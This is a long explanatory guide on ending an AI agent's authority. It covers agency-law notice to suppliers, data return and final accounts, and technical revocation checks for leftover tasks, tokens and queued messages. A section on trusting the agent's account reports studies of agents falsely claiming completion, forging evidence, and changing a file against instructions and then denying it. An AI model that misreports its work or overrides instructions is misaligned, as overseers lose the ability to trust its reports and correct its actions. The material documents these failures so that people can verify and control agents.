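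These rulings fit digital credentials imperfectly, because investigating a government's borrowing powers takes work, while software can check a token in a fraction of a second. If checking is a normal part of accepting that kind of token, or the firm has asked the third party to check, skipping it will be hard to defend. A court could quite easily reach that conclusion under the UNIDROIT and German rules, which cover what the third party ought to have known.

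Bergson considers the related objection that courts, by asking which inquiries a reasonable person would have made, may in effect require inquiries every time. He replies that a third party has to ask only when something it already knows gives it a reason to. An expired date or a reply of "revoked" would clearly be such a reason. A status service that doesn't respond is more ambiguous, since the cause may be an ordinary fault. In that case, the third party could reasonably go ahead with a routine order for letters but hold an unusually large one until somebody at the firm confirms it.

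### An order ten days after the end

On day 24, ten days after the agent's authority ended, the supplier receives an order from the agent's mailbox for 2,000 letters at 60 cents each. The supplier accepts the order, prints the letters and sends a bill for $1,200. The table shows who would probably have to pay, assuming that nothing about the order looks odd and that the supplier has not seen any notice on the firm's website.

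| What the firm did on day 14 | Restatement § 3.11 | UNIDROIT | German code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Wrote to the supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Posted a notice on its website | Firm | Firm | Firm |

If the firm did nothing, the supplier can rely on the owner's letter. The order is typical, and a ten-day gap is not suspicious. The firm's best argument would be that the supplier knew about the deadline, for example because the agent had mentioned it in an earlier email.

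If the firm's written notice reached the supplier, the supplier can't charge the firm for the new order. The firm can still adopt the order, and a court may well treat knowingly using the letters as adoption. Under § 177 of the German code, the supplier can ask the firm to decide, and silence for two weeks counts as refusal.

The website notice fails because a printer has no reason to read its customers' websites before filling routine orders. Williston accepts a published notice for people who might know of the agent but have never dealt with it, because the principal can't find them all. Those who have dealt with the agent need direct notice. The result is the same under section 171 of the German code, because the owner announced the authority in a letter and has to revoke it the same way. The notice would work much better against a different printer that had only seen the agent's profile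 on the website.

If the firm sends the supplier a direct notice on day 25, after the supplier has accepted the order, the notice prevents further orders but doesn't undo the existing contract. The firm could ask the supplier to stop printing and offer to pay for the work already done.

### Whom to tell and what to write

The firm should start with the people and companies that have dealt with the agent. Their names should be in the register, but the office manager should also search the mailbox's sent messages, the card statements and the sub-agent's messages, because the agent may have contacted people without recording it. The firm should then contact those who received a letter or introduction but never replied. It should write to everyone in both groups individually and post a notice on its website for people it can't identify. Banks need their own notice, because the rules on card payments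 often also depend on whether the bank knows that permission has ended.

The notice should come from a person the recipient already knows and shouldn't come from the agent's mailbox. In the records example, the owner should write to the supplier, as on day 3. The message could read:

> "As of 17:00 today, the AI agent that used our records mailbox no longer acts for us. Please do not accept any more orders or instructions from that address, even if they refer to earlier ones. We will pay for order 118, which you have already accepted. Only our office manager can now place orders for us. Please reply to confirm that you received this notice. To check that it is genuine, call the number you already have for us."

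The notice gives the exact time because an order sent at 16:30 was still authorised. It also states what will happen to work in progress, so that the supplier doesn't cancel letters the firm needs. Its last sentence matters because a fraudster could send a similar notice that names a new person to take orders from.

If the supplier uses software to process orders, the firm should ask a person there to remove the mailbox from the list of approved buyers, because a reply from the software doesn't show that anybody has changed its settings. The firm should keep the person's reply, and telephone if none arrives within a day or two.

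If the ending is planned, the owner can write to third parties a few days earlier and say when the agent's authority will end. In an emergency, the firm should call the suppliers that could lose the most and then confirm in writing. It shouldn't wait until it knows exactly what went wrong, because any order a supplier accepts in the meantime may bind the firm.

### Public registers and status checks

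A register protects the firm best when a transaction can't go through without it. In 1975, British Columbia allowed a principal to file a notice at the Land Registry that a power of attorney had ended. According to the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia, the filing prevented registration of any land document the attorney signed after the authority had ended, even if neither the attorney nor the buyer knew about it. A status service for AI agents can do the same if the third party's system refuses any agent whose entry has closed, but it doesn't help when a third party, such as a printer, takes orders by email without checking the service.

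Blycha and colleagues propose a much wider system that would register AI systems to identified legal persons and use software to check the applicable rules before each act. If many businesses used such a system, a firm might be able to tell all of them that an agent's authority had ended by closing one entry, but for now it still has to write to its suppliers.

A status page also obliges the firm to keep it current. If it still lists the records agent as active on day 24, anyone who checks will see a current statement from the firm that the agent has authority. That could leave the firm worse off than if it had no page, so whoever ends the agent's authority should update the page at the same time.

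The third party shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether it still has authority, just as the firm shouldn't rely on the agent's word that it has finished. The British Columbia law had a similar weakness, because it treated an attorney's sworn declaration that he knew of no termination as conclusive proof that he knew of none. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia had called this device "ill conceived".

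### Messages that still arrive

The office manager should first look for unsent messages. The agent may have scheduled an order for next week or left one in a queue, and cancelling it is easier than disputing it with the supplier. If the supplier has received orders but not accepted them, the firm should also tell the supplier which ones it still wants.

The mailbox should then stop sending messages, other than automatic replies, but keep receiving them for a few months. Those replies can tell people that the agent has retired and whom to contact. The individual notices are still needed, because an automatic reply goes only to people who write to the address, and the supplier's software may discard it.

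Somebody also has to read incoming messages. An order confirmation on day 24 shows that the supplier still mistakenly trusts the mailbox. If the firm ignores this mistake, it may become liable under § 2.05 of the Restatement. The office manager should therefore reject the order the same day, before the supplier starts printing. If letters arrive from an unauthorized order, staff should set them aside unused until the firm decides whether to accept them.

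When the messages stop, the firm can close the mailbox, but it shouldn't give the same address to another agent. A supplier that missed the notice could mistake the new agent's messages for orders placed under the old letter.

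## Returning property and giving a final account

Once the supplier has received notice and the keys no longer work, the agent can't act for the firm. But the provider may still have copies of the customer records on its machines, and the firm may not know exactly what the agent bought or changed. Agency law gives a former agent duties on both points.

Under § 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or for a third party's. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that this duty continues after the agency ends. The duty not to compete with the principal normally ends when the agency does. If the provider were legally the firm's agent, it could start working for a rival on day 15 but could not give the rival the firm's customer list.

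The provider also could not train its next model on the customer records unless the firm consented. Under § 8.06, the agent must disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover either a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. A clause that lets a provider use data "to improve our services" might be too vague to meet this test.

Section 8.12, as DeMott summarises it, says an agent must not mix the principal's money or other property with anyone else's or make it look like the agent's own. The agent must also keep accounts and give them to the principal. These duties are harder to meet when a provider runs several customers' servers in one cloud account under its own name.

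### An account that came 21 months late

The Supreme Court of Nebraska's *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* (1986) shows how a poor account can hurt an agent. Walker Land and Cattle, a partnership, managed a farm owned by the Daubs, an Omaha couple, for a 5% commission. For the 1978 and 1979 crop years, it gave them a single handwritten sheet with mostly rounded expenses and no supporting documents. The Daubs dismissed the partnership in April 1981, after it sold the 1980 crop without repaying a loan they had partly guaranteed. They did not receive a full accounting until January 1983.

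The court quoted the older Restatement (Second), under which an agent should record the people involved, the dates and amounts of things received, and the payments made, and take the usual receipts. It put the burden of proof on the partnership because the partnership had run the business and controlled the accounts. The partnership lost its $4,494.73 fee for 1980, partly because of the delay and partly because it had diverted borrowed money.

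Many invoices were missing, and most of the others didn't show which farm an expense was for. Even so, the court accepted the late account as reasonably certain and ordered the Daubs to pay $14,392.34, down from the trial court's $23,075.78. An AI agent's cloud bill has the same defect as those invoices if it doesn't show which task each server was for.

### Inspecting records that the agent owns

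In *Yasuda Fire & Marine Insurance Co of Europe Ltd v Orion Marine* (1995), Mr Justice Colman decided whether an insurer could inspect its former agents' records. The agents were two associated companies that had underwritten insurance for Yasuda. They stopped taking on new risks at the end of 1991 but continued to manage the existing ones. Their contracts let Yasuda inspect and copy the records, but made the records the agents' property. According to i-law's 1995 report, the dispute arose when the agents refused inspection or copying, and it covered computer databases as well as documents.

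Colman ruled for Yasuda. An agent enters into contracts that bind the principal, so the principal is entitled to know its rights and obligations under them. The agent keeps the records to preserve that information. Yasuda still needed the information after the agency ended, and could get it by inspecting and copying the records without owning them.

Fairstar, a shipping company, had a similar problem with its former chief executive, Mr Adkins, who had worked through a service company rather than as an employee. According to Mondaq's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins and Claranet Limited*, Fairstar's server automatically forwarded his emails to his private address and then deleted its own copies. Emails that he sent from home never reached the server. After a hostile takeover, Fairstar wanted to read the business emails on his computer.

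Fairstar based its claim on owning the content of the emails, because a claim under the contract would have had to go to the Dutch courts. The High Court rejected the claim, holding that information cannot be property. Inforrm's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins* (2013) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed the result without deciding who owned the content. Lord Justice Mummery called the property argument "a distraction from the centrality of the agency relationship". A principal can generally require its agent to produce documents about the principal's affairs, even after the agency ends, and a computer file can count as a document. Fairstar could therefore inspect and copy the emails.

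An AI provider could easily put a customer in Fairstar's position by moving incoming mail to its own servers and deleting it from the customer's mailbox. Mummery noted, however, that no third party was claiming the emails in that case. A provider whose logs mix several customers' data would have a stronger reason to refuse one customer direct access, although it could still extract that customer's data.

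The same duty could help an owner's heirs. In 2016, the administrator of a dead man's estate sought records from companies that had invested for him. According to New Law Journal's *Fiduciary duty* (2016), the Commercial Court declared that the companies had to account for the transactions, keep proper records and provide them on request. Law Journals' *Khouj v Acropolis* reports that the court considered *Yasuda* and held that the duty to provide documents survives termination.

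A right to inspect documents does not necessarily include a right to have them all handed over. The blog Corporate Law and Governance (2014) describes a High Court ruling that a former director had no implied duty to hand over all his old company's documents when he left. Even owning the information may not be enough. In *C&S Associates UK Ltd v Enterprise Insurance Company Plc* (High Court of Justice, 2015), a contract made all data on motor insurance claims the insurer's property. While the contract was running, the insurer demanded that its claims handler send 1,500 paper files to the insurer's solicitors. The handler offered inspection at its own office. Mr Justice Males held that this offer was enough, because the handler needed the files to do the work and earn its fees.

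The contract gave the insurer a stronger right at the end, which was to have the files delivered, or to have the handler keep them for three years and then destroy or return them. A firm that hires an AI agent should ask for a similar clause, because these English cases would help the firm only if a court treated the provider as its agent. The clause should name the export format and the date by which the provider will delete its own copies. It should also bar the provider from withholding data during a fee dispute, since DeMott notes that an agent may have a lien, a right to keep the principal's property until the principal pays.

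### What to transfer, delete or restrict

The firm should collect what it needs before the provider deletes anything. Some of it, such as saved memory or a search index, may be hard to recognise. Saved memory consists of notes an agent keeps for later sessions, like "the owner prefers blue envelopes". A search index is a rearranged copy of documents that lets an agent find passages quickly. Deleting the original files often leaves the index and the customer details in it intact.

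| What the agent or provider holds | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and conversion scripts | Transfer, then delete the provider's copy | The firm may later need to explain how a record changed |
| Copied customer records | Restrict, then delete once the owner has checked the new system | They may be the only good copy until then |
| Saved memory | Transfer useful notes and delete the rest | It may contain customer details or old permissions |
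| Search index | Delete | The firm can rebuild it from the records |
| Unspent balance | Get a refund or transfer it | Closing the account first may forfeit the money |
| Domain name | Transfer | If it lapses, a stranger can register it and receive its email |
| Account in the agent's or provider's name | Transfer if still needed; otherwise export the data and close it | Password resets may go to an address the firm doesn't control |
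| Logs | Keep under restriction until a fixed date | Somebody may dispute what the agent did |

Saved memory can cause trouble even if nobody steals it. If it contains the note "orders from the records mailbox are approved", a new agent that reads it next year may treat the old permission as current. The provider may also have passed data to other companies, such as the one that hosts the language model, and the firm should ask for their names. DeMott describes a New York case in which the court held that a sub-agent could owe a duty of confidentiality without signing an agreement, but a written promise to delete the data is much easier to enforce.

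### Deleting data without losing the evidence

If the provider deletes everything on day 14, the firm may be unable to show whether the agent placed an order that arrives on day 24. Keeping everything leaves the firm with a log of customers' addresses that an intruder could steal. Data-protection law may also require the firm to delete personal data it no longer needs, while tax rules require it to keep invoices for years.

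Separating revocation from deletion removes much of this conflict. Surapani and colleagues treat an agent's identity as having a lifecycle, and four states are enough to describe it: registered, active, suspended and retired. The records agent is registered when the firm creates its identity and active once it can work. If the office manager suspects a problem on day 8, the agent is suspended, so its credentials stop working but the firm can restore its access. On day 14 it is retired, and nobody may reactivate it.

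Retiring the agent ends its access immediately, but the firm can set a separate deletion date for each kind of data. The firm should keep the agent's name and identifiers in its files after removing the identity from live systems. Otherwise, a log entry may show only that "identity 4471" deleted a customer record, with no way to find out what identity 4471 was.

The firm rarely needs to keep the whole log. It can answer most questions with the time of each action, the identifier of the credential, the item that changed and the person who approved the change. It can delete the contents of customer records and any passwords once nobody disputes them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a full record may expose sensitive data, while a summary may omit evidence needed to challenge a decision. The firm could therefore lock away the full log for a few weeks, where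 neither the agent nor the provider can edit it, and then keep only the shorter version.

### What remains in the firm's own records

Removing the agent doesn't reverse its decisions. If the sub-agent merged two different customers' records on day 9, the mistake will stay in the firm's database until somebody finds it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title phrase for what an AI system leaves in an organisation after it is withdrawn. This includes contaminated records, work routines still built around the system, skills that staff have lost, damaged public trust, responsibilities nobody has taken on, and harm to particular people that hasn't been put right.

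Frimpong illustrates the framework with two cases but measures none of the six kinds. The first case is a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned because it penalised women. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so any lasting influence is an inference.

The second case has much better evidence. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and official reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case shows that serious harm can outlast a system, but this system scored people for fraud and was not an agent with keys and subscriptions. The case also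 doesn't show that Frimpong's proposed withdrawal checklist would have helped.

Under the checklist, an organisation saves its decision logs, checks its data for contamination and names someone responsible for what remains. Frimpong recognises that few organisations will volunteer evidence against themselves, and expects the checklist to work mainly where regulators or large customers require it.

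The most useful part for the records firm is a test for contaminated data, which checks whether current records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced. To run it, the firm needs a list of every customer whose entries the sub-agent merged, with the old entries beside the new one. That list belongs in the final account because the bills and the register won't show which merges were wrong.

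### A model final account

On day 15, the office manager prepares the account from the register and gives it to the owner. The account begins with the money, excluding the provider's fee.

| Money | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Received: refund for a five-hour server outage on day 8 | $4.00 | Cloud company's statement |
| Spent: two servers for 288 hours at $0.80 an hour together | $230.40 | Cloud company's statement |
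| Spent: one month of the data-checking subscription | $49.00 | Card statement |
| Net amount paid | $275.40 | Card statement |
| Owed: order 118, 400 letters at $0.60 | $240.00 | Supplier's confirmation |
| Total cost | $515.40 | |

The next part lists what the agent opened or used. Anything still open has an owner and a date so it doesn't become an orphaned resource.

| Item | Position on day 15 | Owner and next date |
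|---|---|---|
| API key and cloud sign-in | Revoked on day 14 | Closed |
| Permission to use the card | Withdrawn on day 14 | Closed |
| Copying job | Deleted after its run on day 14 | Closed |
| Data-checking subscription | Cancelled; the paid month ends on day 34 | Bookkeeper, check for a renewal charge on day 34 |
| Sub-agent | Deleted, according to the provider | Office manager, get written details by day 21 |
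| First server | Deleted, but its disks remain | Office manager, delete the disks by day 44 |
| Second server | Handed over to the accounts department | Head of accounts, review on day 90 |
| 300 queued merges | Suspended | Office manager, decide by day 21 |
| Supplier's permission to take orders | Ended by letter on day 14; no reply yet | Firm's owner, telephone on day 16 |
| Order 118 | Accepted but not delivered | Bookkeeper, pay by day 44 |
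| Mailbox | Receives messages but sends only automatic replies | Office manager, close on day 104 |
| Shortened log | Locked | Bookkeeper, delete on day 379 |

The account ends with what the office manager could not check:

> "The provider says that it has deleted the sub-agent's tokens and saved memory, but we have no other evidence of this. It has not told us when its backups expire. The agent may have opened free accounts, which would not appear on any bill. The sub-agent merged 140 pairs of customers, and staff have checked 40 of them. I will check the other 100 by day 30."

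Without this part, the owner would reasonably assume that somebody had checked all 140 merges. People preparing an account may be tempted to omit it because it looks like an admission of failure. The accountants in the Nebraska Supreme Court case handled gaps sensibly by marking many expenses that they could not assign to a farm as "unallocated" and charging none of them to the Daubs.

If the agent crashes on day 5, the office manager can prepare the same account, with more entries in the last part.

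### How far to trust the agent's own account

An AI agent could draft all of this in seconds, but several studies from 2026 found agents reporting work they had not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the system. Among the kinds of agent that explicitly report completion, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a test built around everyday apps, came with a false claim of success.

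That three-quarters is a share of failures, not of all reports. An agent with this rate that failed 20 of 100 tasks would report success on about 15 of those 20. If it also reported its 80 real successes, about one in six of its success reports would be false. The rate of false claims was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. This is worrying for closing down because deleting a schedule or cancelling a subscription looks easy. A model's ability to reason at length didn't protect against false claims either.

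Many false reports are partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had put the changes in the wrong place, so the proposal it was supposed to update had not changed. An agent could make the same mistake by deleting a test copy of the 02:00 schedule and leaving the real one running. In this study, 69.3% of unfaithful claims overstated how far the task had succeeded. Some went beyond what had been tested, such as a promise that a program would start normally when the test had not used its real services.

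People who use agents report the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the failures users described involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user's agent said it had updated 15 files when it had missed one. Of the 547 coding incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed, 86 involved unsupported claims of having done or investigated something, and 53 involved forged evidence, such as a fake log. In one incident, an agent changed a configuration file against instructions, then said it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, though the change was still there. Both studies draw on complaints, so neither shows how often agents fail.

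A main agent can also pass on a sub-agent's false report. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The records agent could therefore rely only on the sub-agent's last message when it reports that the sub-agent has stopped. Anthropic now scores false claims of completion when it tests its models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours it has found. Newer models may do better, but the firm can't tell from a confident report whether its own agent has improved.

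Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other public sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only four clearly described a check that was independent of the agent. The sources were chosen for their technical detail, and companies may have checks that they don't publish. Still, the researchers identify a real danger that the system that did the work may also explain and validate it.

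None of these studies measured reports about revoked keys or cancelled subscriptions, but they still justify treating an agent's account as a list of things to check and trusting some entries more than others. If the agent reports that a server is still running, the office manager should act on it, because a false alarm takes only a minute to check. If the agent reports that it has deleted the API key, the entry should stay open until the records system shows the deletion. The office manager should get statements and confirmations directly from the bank, the cloud company and the other services, since an agent that can misreport an action can also paste in a forged receipt. The agent can still sort the charges and draft the tables, but a person should check the entries and sign the account.

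## Checking that nothing can still act

By day 15, most entries in the office manager's final account are marked "revoked", "deleted" or "cancelled". These entries usually record only a request and a system's reply, so something the agent left behind may still be able to change a record, send an order or spend money.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that looks complete but isn't. An agent shares a remote worker, a program on another company's machines, with other users. Before the shutdown, the agent makes a reservation with an online service and queues a message for the worker. Whoever is closing the agent down then cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the agent's process end. Later the worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real effect.

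Suppose the records agent had reserved $300 of extra database capacity, which costs nothing until somebody confirms it, and had queued a message telling the worker to confirm the reservation. The office manager would have seen three good signs on day 14, but the firm could still have received a $300 charge on day 16.

### What the three signs prove

| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
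|---|---|---|
| An acknowledged cancellation | The service received the request and may have tried to stop the task | Whether the work, or anything it started, has stopped |
| A revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials made from it, approvals that services have saved, and work they have already accepted |
| An ended process | One program on one computer has stopped | Remote tasks, timers, queued messages and reservations |

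All three signs together still leave the $300 reservation open, because none of them involves looking in the queue.

An acknowledgement is weak evidence that work has stopped, partly because the standards don't require it to stop. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running jobs, requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may even finish normally. This is reasonable for remote work that can no longer be stopped. But the extension also lets the program that cancelled the task immediately delete its record of it, including the identifier needed to check what happened. Software that closes down agents should keep the identifier and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

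Getting no reply after a cancellation also doesn't show that a tool has stopped. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit does not force a tool to stop when somebody cancels an ordinary request. If the tool finishes anyway, the server withholds the reply, so the person who cancelled hears nothing whether the tool stopped at once or completed its action.

### A cut-off, barriers and a full count

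Zhu and Wang propose a method for closing one source of authority at a time, such as the firm's permission for the records move. They use the word carrier for any object through which authority can outlast the agent, such as a queued message, a timer, a token or a reservation. The method needs a complete list of the systems that the agent's work can reach. It then has six steps:

1. Record a cut-off in a permanent ledger. After it, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under the old permission. The same entry freezes the list of systems and the list of messages sent under that permission that nobody has yet settled.
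2. Find every carrier that relies on the old permission.
3. Place a barrier at each system that can still accept an action. The system checks the barrier at the moment it accepts something, and refuses anything that relies on the old permission.
4. Account for each carrier and each message in transit.
5. Move shared work to another valid source of authority, if it has one.
6. Collect a signed report from each system, and have a separate program check them together.

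The cut-off stops new permissions but not work that already has one, so the firm still needs the barriers. It can't put them up at several companies in the same instant. Suppose the firm records the cut-off at 17:00, the records system has its barrier by 17:02, and the mail service has one by 17:05. At 17:03 the records system refuses a merge, while the mail service still accepts an email. The method permits that email, but the mail service must provide a receipt showing that it accepted the email before its own barrier. Each system's own log records the order of its events, so the two companies' clocks don't have to agree.

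Agency law has a similar gap between the end of an agent's authority and the moment a supplier learns of it.

Messages in transit need their own count because two systems can both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do. One may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the other an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message an identity and require three lists to match:

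messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome.

A message has a final outcome when a barrier blocks it, when it expires at an enforced deadline, or when a system accepts it into a task that is also included in the count. Comparing the total number of messages sent with the total number of outcomes reported is not enough. If the agent sent messages 1, 2 and 3, and the receivers reported outcomes for 1, 2 and 2 again, both totals would be three while message 3 was still on its way.

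The shared worker shows why step 5 is necessary. Suppose it checks addresses, and both the records move and the accounts department have authorised that work. Deleting the worker would interrupt the accounts department, but leaving it alone would let it continue under the records move's permission, which has ended. The method instead switches the task to the accounts department's permission in one indivisible step, after checking that this permission is currently valid. The task must stay the same, so that nobody can use the switch to give the worker more power. If the work needed approval from both sources, the accounts department's permission would not be enough, and the work would have to stop. VERA's formula also preserves authority that has another valid source, but it doesn't account for messages and reservations that agents have already sent.

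### Closed, not closed and cannot tell

The checking program gives one of three verdicts. "Closed" means that every listed system has its barrier and that every carrier and message is accounted for. "Not closed" means that the evidence identifies a particular leftover, such as an open task. "Cannot tell" means that nobody has found a leftover but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. (Zhu and Wang's own terms are quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate.)

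A known leftover is enough for a verdict of "not closed", even when other evidence is missing. For example, if the firm knows that 300 merges are still queued, the verdict is "not closed" even though the provider hasn't answered its questions.

"Closed" doesn't mean that the customer records arrived safely or that anything a system accepted before its barrier was reversed. The shared worker may also still be running, as long as it works under the accounts department's permission.

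A service that has not answered for an hour may still be running, because a broken network link looks the same from outside whether or not the worker behind it has stopped. If the link recovers on day 20, the worker may collect its message then. A timeout shows only how long the firm waited, so Zhu and Wang never let one change "cannot tell" to "closed". They also don't accept repeated failed attempts, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped as grounds for that change.

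An expiry time is good evidence when a system enforces it. If the mail service refuses a token after 17:50, nothing should be able to act through that token after then, provided that the service's clock is reliable and the token wasn't used to start anything else. A task's lifetime under the Model Context Protocol is weaker evidence, because once it has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and later delete it without showing that the underlying work stopped. A task deleted this way belongs under "cannot tell" until somebody checks the system it was meant to change.

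Liu and colleagues, who tested revocations that never reached some of the gateways, built a monitor with a similarly strict test for success. Before it starts, somebody sets the list of gateways, the requests to watch and the observation period. If an action gets through, the violation stays on record even if the missing confirmation arrives later. Only one of the eight test cases was a complete revocation. A rule that relied on receivers having stored the revocation wrongly reported success in the other seven, and a rule that relied on confirmations from every gateway did so in five. The full monitor, which also checked for effects, made no mistakes. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and made the comparison afterwards, but it illustrates why the firm should look for changed records as well as confirmations.

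### How the method did in 17 cases

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of their method on 17 cases and got the specified result in all of them. Seven involved a late action. In the five that compared cancellation, cut-off and barrier directly, a separate worker program confirmed that it had scheduled an action, then acknowledged a cancellation and tried to carry out the action anyway.

| Measures taken | Cases | What happened to the late action |
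|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut-off but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut-off and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut-off and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut-off and barrier, with a program that had loaded the old permissions beforehand | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the same action before anybody intervened, so the comparison shows that the barrier caused the refusals. The small number of cases matters little because the test follows a fixed sequence of events and isn't meant to estimate a failure rate.

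The other ten cases covered the rest of the method. Two with missing evidence ended in "cannot tell", and two with an open task or a message in transit ended in "not closed". In one, shared work moved to another source of authority. Another required receipts for two actions the system had accepted before its barrier. In the remaining four, the system had to reject improper requests, such as an attempt to use one half of a joint permission.

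A separately written checking program matched all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints that normally reveal tampering, so the program could detect the changes only by checking whether the events themselves broke the rules.

All of this ran in a local simulation with no outside service and no real credentials, payments or cloud servers. The "effects" were harmless entries in a file. The results therefore show that the program follows its own rules, but not that any mail service or cloud company could supply the reports it needs.

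The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof with demanding assumptions: the list of systems is complete, every action passes through a barrier, and the systems report accurately. If the firm left the data-checking service off the list, it could receive a "closed" verdict while that service was still accepting requests.

### Services that nobody can show to be closed

Zhu and Wang accept that a check will always end in "cannot tell" if the service offers no reliable way to ask about a task's status, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Two such services could look identical from outside even if one had finished its work and the other was about to act. Better analysis would not help, because the observer never receives the information that would distinguish them.

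The firm may be in this position with the sub-agent on the provider's machines, but it can still protect what the sub-agent would act on. If the sub-agent can change customer records only through the records system, the firm can have that system refuse the sub-agent's credentials and then check that it does. If the check succeeds, the sub-agent can no longer change those records. The firm still won't know what the sub-agent might do with data it has already copied, or whether it can act through some other service.

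Checking before day 1 which of these four things a service offers makes the problem easier to avoid. An online service that lets an agent make reservations but gives no way to list or cancel them is a poor choice for a task that has to end cleanly.

### When a test run is over

People who evaluate agents similarly have to decide when a test run is finished. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) reviewed the public documents of ten evaluations, most of them well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents). None clearly stated what happens to work that is still running at scoring time. Six gave no rule, and two gave a partial one. The question didn't arise for the other two, because their tools finish each change before returning an answer.

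The same documents explained resetting much better. Eight clearly described how the benchmark resets or deliberately keeps its data between runs, and the other two did so partly. RE-Bench was one of the six without a rule on unfinished work. It lets agents run long computations in the background but doesn't explain what happens to those computations when time runs out.

Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten benchmarks deliberately, and only one reviewer classified them, so the counts don't describe benchmarks in general. Some benchmarks may also have safeguards in private code that their documents omit.

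A small experiment shows how much the timing can matter. The researchers replayed fixed actions in which an agent asks a service to write a value and the service acknowledges the request before writing it. With delays of 25 to 250 milliseconds, scoring when the agent stopped recorded no successes in 150 runs, while scoring after the write finished recorded success in all 150. When two runs shared the service, a late write from one also changed the other's result in 150 of 200 pairs. The researchers imposed these delays, so the figures show how the error arises but not how common it is.

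In real cyber-security tests, later runs have also found and used instructions and files that one agent left behind, according to an August 2026 UK AI Security Institute report cited by Casheekar and Tangirala.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent leaves nothing running. The cleanup checks in *InfraBench* are more relevant.

Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping an open-effects record, a list of everything that may still change after a run stops. It lists each item's identifier for querying the system directly, its status, and the time and source of the last observation. "Cancellation requested" and "cancelled" are separate statuses. The firm could add the same columns to its register, which would keep people from mistaking an acknowledgement of a request for its result.

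### A cheaper check for the records move

A small firm can't install barriers in other companies' systems, and official guidance may not tell it how to check its work. *Decommission*, the Australian Government's addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI, tells agencies to shut down each agent's processes, deal with its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. It doesn't set a test to show that these steps worked. The firm should finish its own check before it removes any logs, because they will hold some of the best evidence.

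The check starts with the old credentials. On day 14, before revoking the API key, the office manager uses it to send a harmless request, such as asking how many customer records exist. Once the revoked key has had time to stop working everywhere, the manager sends the same request again. If the first request hadn't succeeded, a refusal now might only mean that somebody had mistyped the key. Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO's closed permissions in the same way.

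The test also has to return an error stating that the key is invalid, since a network error or a message about too many requests doesn't show that the key has stopped working. The test request should never change data or spend money. Testing a refresh token that still works creates a new access token, which somebody then has to revoke. The firm probably never held the provider's tokens for the mailbox, so the office manager should check the mail service's list of connected applications instead.

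One refusal may not be enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the fault left four of eight gateways uninformed. If each attempt reached a gateway at random, a single attempt would have a 50% chance of missing the fault, and five attempts would have a chance of

(1/2)^5 ≈ 3%.

A service may send every request from the same office to the same gateway, so it is worth trying from a different network too.

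Next, the office manager waits through one full run of the schedule. On the morning of day 15, the manager checks the records system's log for a refused sign-in at 02:00, which the scheduled job would probably have left if it still existed. Unchanged customer records are not enough to show that the job has gone, because its key has been revoked and a surviving job would fail without changing anything. If the register had also listed a weekly job, the manager would have to wait a week.

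Waiting for a full billing cycle takes longer. The subscription would renew on day 34, so the bookkeeper checks the card statement then. If the cloud company's billing month ends on day 30, that bill combines proper charges from before day 14 with charges for anything left running afterwards. The first bill without charges from the task itself covers days 31 to 60. It will still include charges for the first server's disks, which the firm is keeping until day 44, so the bookkeeper should work out the expected amount in advance. If the cloud company shows daily costs, the bookkeeper could spot a forgotten server within a day or two.

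Finally, the office manager compares the register with each service's own lists: servers, disks and schedules in the cloud account, keys in the records system, and applications connected to the mailbox. The comparison has to go in both directions, because a service may still list an item that the register shows as deleted, or may list something that nobody registered. Cloud companies often show only one region at a time, so a server in another region is easy to overlook. The comparison is worth repeating after the billing cycle, in case something has created new resources in the meantime.

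| Test | A good result | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try the old credentials | The service refuses them as invalid, from more than one network | Other keys the agent created, and work that no longer needs a key, such as the $300 reservation |
| Wait through one full schedule | No changes and no refused sign-ins at 02:00 | A monthly job that nobody registered, or an email set for day 40 |
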